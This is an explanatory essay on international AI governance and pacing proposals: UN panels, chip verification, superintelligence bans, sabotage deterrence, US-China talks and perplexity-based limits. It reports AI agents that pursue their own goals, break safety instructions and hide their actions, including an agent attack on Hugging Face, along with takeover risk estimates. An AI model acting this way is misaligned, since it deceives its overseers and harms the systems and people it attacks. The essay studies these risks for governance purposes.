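The International AI Safety Report grew out of a summit that Britain hosted in 2023. Its interim version was the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, and the first full report followed in January 2025. The British peer Lord Hunt, in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, cites a later edition's warning that AI systems could end up outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it.

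The UN General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members serve as individuals, and the UN does not review or approve their findings. The panel's first publication, its *Preliminary Report* of 1 July 2026, warned that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. It also described a version of Collingridge's dilemma, in which the evidence becomes clear only when it may be too late to act. Business Standard's *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report* adds that existing safety tools often depend on limited test data that companies choose to disclose.

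The panel includes only findings with broad scientific support, its co-chair Maria Ressa explained in The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). This makes the findings harder for governments to dismiss but delays warnings about anything new. The panel therefore publishes shorter briefs between its annual reports. The first, on the Hugging Face attack, appeared two months after OpenAI admitted its role in it.

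A brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done (*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026). Co-chair Yoshua Bengio said researchers had long named three conditions for losing control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. He said all three had now occurred together outside a laboratory. The brief doesn't predict a severe loss of control, but it doesn't treat the uncertainty as reassuring.

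A majority of UN members can keep such a panel running even if a leading AI power objects. But the panel can't make a company hand over records, its mandate excludes military AI, and it would lose most of its value if developers stopped publishing what they know. Its next annual report is due for a UN meeting in New York in May 2027.

### A joint laboratory

Twelve European countries founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954 to build machines that none of them could easily afford alone. Its founding treaty rules out military work and requires the laboratory to make its results public. Hatz lists CERN among the most common models for international AI bodies.

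A CERN for AI could be a safety laboratory, where members share the cost of learning how to test and control advanced systems. More ambitiously, it could build the most advanced systems itself, in place of competing companies. In 2023, OpenAI's founders suggested that major governments might set up such a project, which many existing efforts would join.

A safety laboratory could start with a few willing countries, but a joint developer would need the United States and probably China, because they have most of the computing power. According to The Indian Express article *Why the UN’s first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*, the United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, China had 15 per cent and all other countries had 10 per cent. A laboratory that acquired every one of those clusters outside the United States and China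 would have less than a seventh as much computing power as the United States.

CERN's openness would also be hard to copy. Published findings about a new particle give nobody a military or commercial lead, but a published method for making AI more capable would help every developer, including careless ones. If the laboratory kept such methods secret, its members would have to agree on who could see them, and each would suspect the others of passing them to companies at home. A laboratory that replaced all its competitors would concentrate power in whoever ran it.

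### An agency with inspectors

In the same 2023 post, OpenAI's founders wrote that superintelligence would eventually need "something like an IAEA". This international authority would oversee any project above a threshold of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, and limit how widely developers released their systems. Projects below the threshold would need no licence. The founders thought companies could begin by voluntarily following the rules the authority was likely to set, and that individual countries could then enforce them. They also wanted the authority to focus on existential risk and leave each country to decide matters such as what an AI system may say.

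Copying the IAEA's nuclear inspections exactly would leave out the countries that matter most. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires members without nuclear weapons to accept inspection of all their nuclear material, while the five recognised nuclear powers decide for themselves which civilian sites to offer. Under the same arrangement, an AI agency would have full access everywhere except the United States and China. If it caught either country breaking the rules, it would report to the Security Council, where both have a veto.

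Even an agency with equal access everywhere might fall behind. According to Hatz, critics of an international agency often argue that AI develops faster than such an institution can respond.

Some proposals try to give states a reason to join. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", named after Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace, would have members regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI widely and jointly restrict supplies to non-members. Emery-Xu and colleagues propose an adapted Non-Proliferation Treaty that would allow a limited number of states to have advanced AI, set rules on its use and require them to share the benefits with other states. The Montreal Protocol used a similar mixture of trade restrictions and aid, but the CFCs it restricted had substitutes. Hatz warns that clubs of advanced states could deepen global inequality, a complaint countries have long made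 about the nuclear regime.

### Why inspectors would count chips

Verification means checking that a party is keeping an agreement without relying on its word. AI models depend on algorithms, data and computing power. Algorithms and data can be emailed, but computing power requires hardware that has to be manufactured, shipped and installed. Sastry and colleagues, whose 2024 study Hatz summarises, argue that chips are the best input to govern because they are tangible and come from a concentrated supply chain. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of those chips.

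A large training run also needs a great many chips. The number is

*N* = *C* ÷ (*r* × *u* × *T*),

where *C* is the total number of arithmetic operations, *r* the number a chip can do each second, *u* the fraction of that speed it achieves in practice and *T* the time in seconds. Take a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the European Union's threshold for systemic risk. Nvidia's H100, a chip released in 2022, can do about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. At 40 per cent of that speed for 90 days, the run needs about 32,000 chips. If each uses 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, the site draws 45 megawatts, enough for tens of thousands of homes. Such a site is hard to hide from satellites or the local power company.

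Inspectors could keep a register of every advanced chip from the factory onwards and visit data centres to compare serial numbers. They would then have to find out how the chips had been used, because the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally record a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would later give a full account of the training run to inspectors, who could repeat small parts of it to see whether the results matched the snapshots.

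Researchers often compare chips with uranium, and in some respects chips would be easier to control.

| | Uranium | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting | Inspectors weigh it in bulk, with some error | Inspectors can count chips one by one |
| Detection | Radiation and tiny traces give it away | Only large sites stand out, mainly by their power use |
| Access | A user needs the material itself | A user can rent chips in another country |
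| Lifespan | Far longer than any treaty | Newer chips make old ones uncompetitive within years |
| Amount needed | Physics sets a minimum for a bomb | The amount falls as algorithms improve, with no known minimum |
| Product | Every bomb needs more material | One trained model can yield unlimited copies |

Even a good register might miss enough chips to matter. If the world had 20 million chips like the H100 and inspectors could account for 99 per cent of them, the missing 200,000 would be enough for six simultaneous runs of the size described above.

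Remote access to advanced chips is already a practical problem. In November 2026 the United States began requiring licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, to stop Chinese companies using them through data centres there, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. It exempted companies headquartered in the United States, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The United States has used chip controls to stay ahead of China, so China may see any chip-based inspection system as another attempt to do so. A joint system would also have to cover Chinese-made chips.

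Better algorithms weaken chip controls over time, just as they undermine the European Union's computing threshold. Cunningham and colleagues estimate a threefold improvement each year. At that rate, the 32,000-chip run would need about 3,600 chips after two years and 400 after four, few enough to fit in one large room. Uranium enrichment also became easier to conceal when centrifuges replaced the vast, power-hungry plants of the 1940s, but a bomb still needed about the same amount of enriched uranium. Nobody knows of a similar minimum for AI.

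Inspectors could keep lowering the threshold, but they would have to visit more and more ordinary data centres. Chip controls would therefore delay the spread of any given ability and would work better at the frontier, where developers keep using larger clusters.

Once a developer releases a model for anyone to download, the chips used to train it no longer matter much, because running a copy takes far fewer. Sastry and colleagues point out that this has no nuclear equivalent. An agreement that relied on counting chips would also need rules on releasing models and protecting them from theft.

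Hatz also reports a more hopeful study by Mauricio Baker, which concludes that verifying AI agreements could become no harder than verifying nuclear ones, provided governments concentrate on hardware and develop the technical methods and institutions in advance. The second condition is demanding because diplomats can't rely on unfinished methods. Inspection would also bring back the conflict that helped defeat the Baruch Plan, because inspectors who can see what a rival's data centre is computing may also learn the rival's secrets.

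### A treaty against superintelligence

Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, argues that governments must prohibit the development of superintelligence everywhere because regulation and inspection would leave the main danger in place. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Persuasion, June 2026), he writes that the international security system is based on the assumption that people control the most dangerous weapons, but superintelligent systems would pursue their own objectives. He sees no technical way in sight to keep people in charge of them, and says capabilities are growing much faster than the research on controlling them.

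Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, writes that a ban on superintelligence might begin with national bans and bilateral agreements, while the United States and its allies deterred anyone else from developing it. Other AI, including AI for defence, would remain legal. On 8 September, Alex Sobel, a British member of Parliament, introduced a bill that would impose a ban at home and require the government to seek an international one. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced similar legislation, and ControlAI has shared its own draft with congressional offices from both parties.

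Hunt proposes an international moratorium. He cites a coalition that wanted development to stop until scientists agreed it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. A moratorium may be easier to sign than a permanent ban because states would not have to give up the technology forever. They would still have to agree on what counts as scientific consensus, and a government that wanted to resume could look for scientists who shared its view.

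A ban on superintelligence has to define it before it exists and prohibit the steps that lead to it, because testing a finished system would come too late. A draft agreement that MIRI researchers published in 2025 would have a coalition led by the United States and China limit the computing used in a training run and track chips to enforce the limit. It would also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. The research ban addresses the risk that better algorithms would let developers build superintelligence within the computing limit. It is much harder to enforce than a limit on chips, because a few people may be able to devise a new algorithm on a whiteboard. Governments would have to monitor scientists as well as data centres.

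Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a direct reply to Miotti, calls such solutions unrealistic and ineffectual. It argues that AI able to design a deadly virus might also design a vaccine against every such virus, so a ban could remove tools people need to survive. It instead supports clear government standards and independent testing, as with aircraft and railways. Miotti can answer that narrower AI would remain legal and could still develop vaccines. The article's objection is stronger if the most useful scientific systems need the general ability that a ban would forbid, or if a limit on computing unintentionally restricts them.

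A ban needs the agreement of every state that could build superintelligence, which for now mainly means the United States and China. A country that secretly continued could gain an enormous advantage, or lose control of what it had built. Miotti has some influential sympathisers, and he quotes Vice President JD Vance telling AI companies, "if you're building Frankenstein, stop". But neither the US nor the Chinese government has proposed a treaty.

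### Deterrence by sabotage

Rival states might restrain each other without a signed agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now at Meta, describe one such arrangement, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return.

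A state that sees a rival trying to build superhuman AI has a reason to intervene, because the rival might succeed and dominate everyone else, or lose control of the system. The state could start by spying, then secretly corrupt the training run, and finally attack the power supply or bomb the data centre. If every state expects such a response, none has much to gain from trying to build the system. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this already broadly describes the position of the leading AI powers. They recommend that governments make their intentions clear and keep the largest data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

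MAIM needs no treaty or inspectorate, but each state must know what the others are doing. Mutual assured destruction threatened retaliation for a nuclear attack, which nobody could overlook. Under MAIM, a government would have to act before a rival built superhuman AI, based on an estimate of how close the rival was. Even METR, which often has the developer's help, can measure current models only within wide margins. A government might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one, especially if better algorithms let the dangerous project run in smaller data centres.

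Sabotage may also achieve little. Around 2010 the Stuxnet worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and went on enriching uranium. An AI developer can store copies of a partly trained model in several places and resume training elsewhere. A state whose data centre had been bombed might retaliate against other kinds of targets. Jones (2025), in *From nuclear stability to AI safety*, a commentary for the European Leadership Network, calls the nuclear analogy provocative and argues that it is too dangerous to wait and see what destruction MAIM would cause.

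According to Hatz, Baum and colleagues suggest using deterrence for the opposite purpose. States would threaten to retaliate against anyone who attacked essential AI infrastructure, so that rival AI powers could coexist fairly peacefully. This might prevent a war over data centres, but it would also protect a project that was about to lose control of its system.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

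After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September 2026, the United States and China announced two much smaller first steps, a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for contacting each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which match closely except that the White House calls the technology "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese government calls it AI.

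Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that before the summit Trump had said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", while Xi called for it to remain under human control. The White House gave no starting date for the planned US-China communication channel for AI incidents. It also did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each side would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

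In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says one likely reason for a call on the channel would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a higher threshold, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo adds that the two governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on when to share those reports, and probably assign technical staff to the job.

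The Hugging Face attack shows why domestic reporting has to come first. OpenAI didn't realise its agents were responsible until nine days after the intrusion began. If their target had been a Chinese hospital, Beijing would have seen an attack from American computers, and Washington would have had no explanation to offer. By contrast, the first hotline between Washington and Moscow, opened in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis, connected leaders who knew what their own forces were doing.

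A channel also fails if one side refuses to answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Officials may be equally reluctant to discuss an AI accident that exposes a weakness. Triolo says the channel's survival would depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new American chip rule took effect. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports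 that the meeting was friendly, though disputes over chips and export controls remained.

The next day Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a significant change for a president who had said regulation would help China, but says nobody had announced what the guardrails would be, when negotiators would settle them or how they would apply. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

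In 2024 Presidents Xi and Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding sounds broader but may be weaker, because an officer who approves a machine's list of targets in a few seconds has taken part in the decision, and neither country can check how the other's officers work.

Chris McGuire, a former White House official, had suggested that September's modest results were close to the most the relationship would allow. The November announcements went a little further, at least in words. The leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

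### What states said at the UN

Governments disagreed widely about controlling AI during the UN General Assembly's opening week in September 2026. Aguirre (2026) summarizes the week in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, written for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict controls. On 21 September, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. The next day, Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" and warned against killer robots. Presidents Emmanuel Macron of France and Alexander Stubb of Finland wanted stronger controls, while Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The heads of three AI companies addressed the Security Council on 23 September and asked for common standards and better disclosure of incidents.

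Ministers and UN officials at a separate forum in New York urged states to begin negotiating a binding agreement on autonomous weapons in November. The agreement would cover only one military use of AI, but the UN scientific panel's mandate excludes all military uses.

The declaration's supporters make up about a ninth of the UN's 193 members. They can't bind the countries that didn't sign, and agreeing that people should stay in control doesn't settle who would check that they do. Smaller states have some leverage. Aguirre calls on every country to shut out companies that fail basic safety requirements. A large market such as the European Union could threaten to do this without waiting for a treaty, but a small country might mostly deprive its own people of the products.

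### One agency or many

Many researchers doubt that any single existing institution is a good model. Hatz describes an alternative called a regime complex, a group of partly overlapping bodies in which none is in charge of the others. One body might collect evidence, another might set testing standards, and a third might handle emergencies.

The case for separate bodies is mainly practical, because each task needs different participants. A scientific panel benefits from members in every region, an incident channel needs only two governments, and chip controls depend on the few countries that supply chips. If every task had to wait for one treaty, the most reluctant power could block them all. Separate bodies can start when their members are ready, and one can fail without bringing down the rest. The panel and the US-China dialogue both began while Washington was rejecting a global scheme.

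Critics of fragmentation reply that with many small bodies, the hardest task may be left undone. The UN panel's report found dozens of instruments already in use for building ethics and human rights into AI. The report, as quoted in The Indian Express, says these are "fragmented" and concentrated among a few corporations, and that they "rarely measure real-world effectiveness". Adding more instruments would not create a body to carry out inspections. Companies could also choose whichever rules suited them, and a government could use its membership of a weak body as a reason not to join a strong one.

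The nuclear system has similar gaps, even with the IAEA at its centre. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an informal group that coordinates controls on nuclear exports. Jones suggests it as a parallel for controls on AI. The group made it harder for other countries to do what India had done, but India already had the plutonium and the knowledge.

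## Could AI development be paced so that institutions keep up?

Institutions could keep up with AI if they worked faster or if developers went slower. In the 18 months before Illinois's audits begin, AI systems' time horizons would grow about 23-fold if they doubled every four months. To limit that growth to one doubling, the state would have to cut its delay to four months, or developers would have to stretch the doubling time to 18 months. A nine-month delay combined with a nine-month doubling time would have the same effect.

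In June 2026, Dario Amodei argued for faster institutions. According to The Decoder, his proposals included an agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models, and a review at least once a year of which developers the rules should cover. By September he was arguing that developers also had to slow down.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but no leading company did. Most of the 2026 proposals are milder. Some would pace development by limiting how fast developers improve their models, and others would cap it at a level that developers may not pass until they meet a stated condition.

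### From a letter to a speed limit

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that senior executives were among them. They asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026), but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

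OpenAI supported the aim as a company. In its response, which appears in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, it said AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to slow it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Sam Altman saying that pacing might be necessary to allow "enough time for society to harden" around new capabilities.

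In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wanted pacing to begin at once. He wrote that AI was already speeding up its own development and that the Hugging Face attack had shown how a misaligned group of agents could behave. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments then seek an understanding with authoritarian ones.

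Amodei saw little point in the pause that campaigners wanted in 2023. Models then could hardly act in the world or deceive anyone, so studying their alignment was like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study. He thinks an extra year or two of that work, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the danger.

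On 30 November Amodei published a second part. Its principles for legislation include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", in which AI would build its own successors. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successor. Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

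The waiting period would matter most if AI research became very fast. A developer that needs 90 days to build each generation would need 150 to 180 with the wait, and would complete about two generations a year instead of four. If AI cut the work to ten days, it could complete 36 generations a year without the wait and at most five with it. But the wait doesn't limit how much each generation can improve on the last. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI objects that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

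Amodei also wants developers to meet safety thresholds before advancing further. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, complains that Anthropic prefers capability tests for this purpose but has not named one.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an OpenAI essay of 22 November, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross it until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. Developers now rely heavily on reading the reasoning that models write before they answer, and one possible milestone is a successor to that method.

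Eight days later OpenAI published a broader statement, which A News attributes to Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. In it OpenAI proposes limits on how much more capable than people AI may become. These limits would apply even to a perfectly aligned system, because people might be unable to control something far beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety techniques improved or as people became more capable.

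### What perplexity measures

Before a language model becomes a chatbot or an agent, its developer trains it to predict text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. This stage is called pretraining. Perplexity measures how well the resulting model predicts text it has not seen. It is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next:

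perplexity = (*p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p*<sub>*n*</sub>)<sup>−1/*n*</sup>.

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to three tokens. Their product is 1/64, and its cube root is 1/4. The perplexity is the reciprocal, 4. On average, the model's uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among four equally likely options, so a lower score is better.

OpenAI publishes the logarithm of perplexity. The table's third column converts its figures back into the geometric mean of the probabilities, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as most researchers do.

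| Model | Log-perplexity | Average probability given to the right token | What OpenAI observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Not yet known |

The model behind the original ChatGPT scored ten percentage points lower than one that could settle open questions in mathematics. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score. He expects more surprises between 0.70 and 0.68, and wants developers to agree on how to evaluate such models by the time anyone first uses one.

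Pachocki's main worry is that AI will start to improve pretraining. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematical problems for over a year when an upgrade suddenly led to a series of solutions. He thinks a similar run of discoveries about pretraining could come as early as 2027, and that work on alignment and monitoring would probably not advance fast enough to make the full acceleration safe. He attributes only a smaller part of OpenAI's progress in 2026 to automation, so his forecast is based mainly on what happened in mathematics.

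### Why it makes an awkward limit

A model's perplexity depends on the text used to measure it. Code is more regular than most prose, so the same model would score differently on code than on a novel. OpenAI used a fixed sample of its own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, and other companies have not published comparable figures. A limit shared by all developers would need a shared test, which each of them would have to keep out of its training data, because a model trained on the test could score well by having memorized it.

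The score also depends on how software splits the text into tokens. Suppose a model gives the word "unhappy" a probability of 1/4. If the word is one token, its perplexity is 4. If the software splits it into "un" and "happy" and the model gives each piece a probability of 1/2, the word is just as likely, but the perplexity is 2. According to the technical notes in *Perplexity of a probability distribution*, changing the vocabulary is enough to lower the score. Developers can largely correct for this by averaging over characters instead of tokens.

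Even OpenAI's series may not be consistent. Mowshowitz notes that the company changed how it splits text after GPT-4 and may not have adjusted the earlier scores. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph comes from how the company took its measurements. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI admits that it tested the models on a small amount of text.

A more serious problem for a legal limit is that perplexity doesn't measure the gains from later training and tools. By OpenAI's measure, GPT-5.2 was hardly better than GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. Yet even the earlier GPT-5 had a time horizon about 60 times as long as GPT-4's, mostly because OpenAI had trained it to reason. If governments had set a cap in 2023 slightly beyond GPT-4's score, developers could have made most of that progress while obeying it.

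The same improvement in perplexity can also bring different gains in ability at different points on the scale. Perplexity has a floor because some of any text is unpredictable, and nobody knows where that floor is. Pachocki expects smaller improvements to bring larger gains in intelligence as models approach the floor. Regulators who allowed equal steps in perplexity might therefore be allowing larger and larger steps in ability.

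OpenAI wants to limit how far AI exceeds people, but perplexity can't measure that either. Language models became better than people at guessing the next token years ago, when they were still worse at most jobs. To compare AI with people, OpenAI would have to rely on the "other evaluations" it wants to use alongside perplexity.

Limiting perplexity has one clear advantage over limiting computing power, which better algorithms undermine. If a developer used a better algorithm to train a stronger model on the same chips, the model's lower perplexity score would reveal the change. Ajeya Cotra of METR calls perplexity a natural quantity to track and limit. It would probably work best as a trigger for closer examination of a new model, with other tests to catch gains from later training.

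### Slowing down to build brakes

Paul Christiano made the most urgent case for slowing down in three lectures in November 2026. He helped invent the training method behind ChatGPT, later led safety work at the US government's main AI agency, and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, though he was speaking for himself. In the version he published with Wiblin, he puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can. He hopes the real chance is much lower, but he sees a high risk within three years and some risk within six to twelve months. He says no model or set of similar cases exists for calculating such a figure.

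Christiano thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they and governments have the security, governance and risk management needed for a sharper slowdown later, when it matters most. The measures he discusses range from transparency and shared safety standards to international coordination. A government that waited for unmistakable danger before preparing might have no legal power to stop a training run and no way to confirm that anyone had stopped.

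Someone could accept all of that and still prefer to delay a slowdown. Political support for one may not last, and researchers might learn more from a month with next year's models than from a month with today's. Amodei's remark about bacteria shows the appeal of waiting, since he now thinks slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little. Christiano's answer is strongest for work that does not require the newest model, such as securing data centres, writing emergency powers into law and training inspectors.

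### Letting citizens decide

Setting a pace involves a judgement about values as well as risks, because people have to decide how much danger they would accept in return for earlier cures or faster growth. In its statement, OpenAI calls the question of how far AI should exceed human intelligence "one that society must answer", but proposes no procedure for answering it.

In September 2026, the political theorist Hélène Landemore suggested in the magazine *Noema* that a citizens' assembly should set the pace of AI development. Organisers choose an assembly's members by lot, so that they roughly resemble the population. The members hear from experts and people on different sides, discuss what they have heard, and vote. Few of them would have a large stake in an AI company, and none would need campaign donations.

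Ireland has shown that a citizens' assembly can work on a divisive question. In April 2017, 99 citizens and a judge recommended changing the constitution's near-total ban on abortion, and in May 2018 about 66 per cent of voters chose to remove it. France's assembly on climate change was less successful. President Macron promised to pass on its proposals "without filter", but the government and parliament weakened or dropped many of them.

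The Irish process took 18 months from the assembly's first meeting on abortion to the referendum, as long as the wait for audits in Illinois. An assembly on AI would have to be quicker, or set conditions in advance for officials to apply. It could bind only the country that created it, and its members would depend on experts, many of whom work or have worked for AI companies.

### Rivals that keep going

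Axios describes the AI companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma. All of them might prefer a general slowdown, but each does better by carrying on, whatever the others do. An agreement could change this if companies detected cheating quickly. For example, if evaluators inside a company noticed a forbidden training run within a month, the company would gain only a month's head start before its rivals resumed work.

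Competitors who agree to hold back their products may also break American antitrust law, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A promise not to release better models could look like such an agreement. Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) advise companies on this risk in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*. Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination would need the government's help.

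Countries face the same dilemma, with no government above them. Amodei insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. Under that condition, a country that slows down alone can delay its progress only by the length of its lead. Suppose that American developers are six months ahead and Chinese developers continue at full speed. If the Americans halve their speed, China catches up after 12 months, and the Americans have made six months' progress. If they stop completely, China catches up after six months, and they have made none. Either way, they have delayed their own progress by six months.

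This is a problem for Amodei's plan, because he hopes to gain a year or two. Chinese developers might also slow down if they had fewer American models to learn from, which would extend the time available. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei would protect the lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips, guarding against the theft of models and preventing unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a rival's outputs. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei believes, so he considers the objection weaker.

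The same controls make it harder to get China to slow down too. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, describing Amodei's proposal as an attempt to "curb China's AI development". A Chinese official who believed that would have little reason to accept a limit from the country withholding the chips.

### Cures that arrive later

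Slowing AI development could delay medical advances that would save lives. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of one that doctors learned to cure a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a third of those deaths as soon as it arrived, a year's delay would result in about 20 million deaths that could have been prevented.

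The delay might also save lives by making a catastrophe less likely. If the catastrophe would kill all 8.2 billion people, the delay breaks even when it lowers the risk by

20 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.0024,

or about a quarter of a percentage point. Anyone who takes Christiano's estimates seriously will think a year could easily achieve that. But if the whole risk is below a quarter of a point, no delay of a year could be worth it on this reckoning, and Narayanan and Kapoor say nobody knows whether the risk is above zero.

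The calculation probably overstates the harm of waiting. New drugs would still need trials, and hospitals could keep adopting existing models while developers held back new ones. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that organisations take decades to absorb a technology, a year's delay at the frontier might do little harm for some time. On the other hand, an AI takeover might not kill everyone, and then the delay would have to reduce the risk by more to justify the same loss of life. Counting future generations would lower the required reduction, since extinction would prevent them from ever existing.

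### The jump after a pause

If developers stop training new models but keep buying chips and improving their algorithms, they build up the means for a much larger training run when they resume. If available computing power grows 2.5-fold in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, as the trends reported by MacAskill and Moorhouse and by Cunningham and colleagues suggest, the first training run after a one-year pause could use 7.5 times as much effective computing power as the last one before it. Without the pause, developers would have released several models during that year, and institutions could have reacted to each.

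A cap that rises in steps would avoid much of the danger of a sudden jump. Developers would have to stop at each threshold even if they had enough chips to pass several at once, and regulators could examine what had changed before letting them continue. Both Pachocki and OpenAI's statement propose successive limits. That danger is a better argument against a pause with a fixed end date and no rules for what follows.

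Companies would still have spare chips under successive limits. If a government lost patience and lifted the limits, or one developer broke them, the jump in AI capabilities would be larger than if nobody had slowed down. Developers could meanwhile use the spare chips to serve customers or do safety research, but nothing would prevent them from switching the chips back to building more capable AI.

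### Who would gain?

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when Amodei first called for a slowdown. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* describes a tension between such warnings and the companies' plans to raise money. Alberto reports that some readers thought the essay was marketing. A leading company might also welcome rules that kept its rivals behind.

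Whether a slowdown protects the leading developers depends on its form. A cap would stop the most advanced developer first and let others catch up, so it would be a strange choice for a company trying to protect its lead. Requiring expensive assessments before training would be a better barrier against competitors. OpenAI also gave up an advantage by publishing its perplexity scores, which competitors can use to judge its progress.

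Lobbying is better evidence of a company's intentions than essays. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI agrees with much of what Amodei proposes but, according to Common Dreams, complains that Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. The draft would have overridden some state laws and prevented the government from blocking dangerous models unless they posed an imminent threat of catastrophe. As a test, Bullock suggests that somebody write the strong federal bill Amodei describes and that Anthropic then say publicly whether it supports the bill.

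### An unwilling government

Trump soon rejected Amodei's call. "Whoever wins AI wins," he said, according to Alberto. The "joint guardrails" Trump announced with Xi in November show he will accept some limits, but neither government has said the guardrails will slow AI development. Without federal support, American companies would have to pace themselves. Antitrust law would be an obstacle, and a company that refused would face no penalty.

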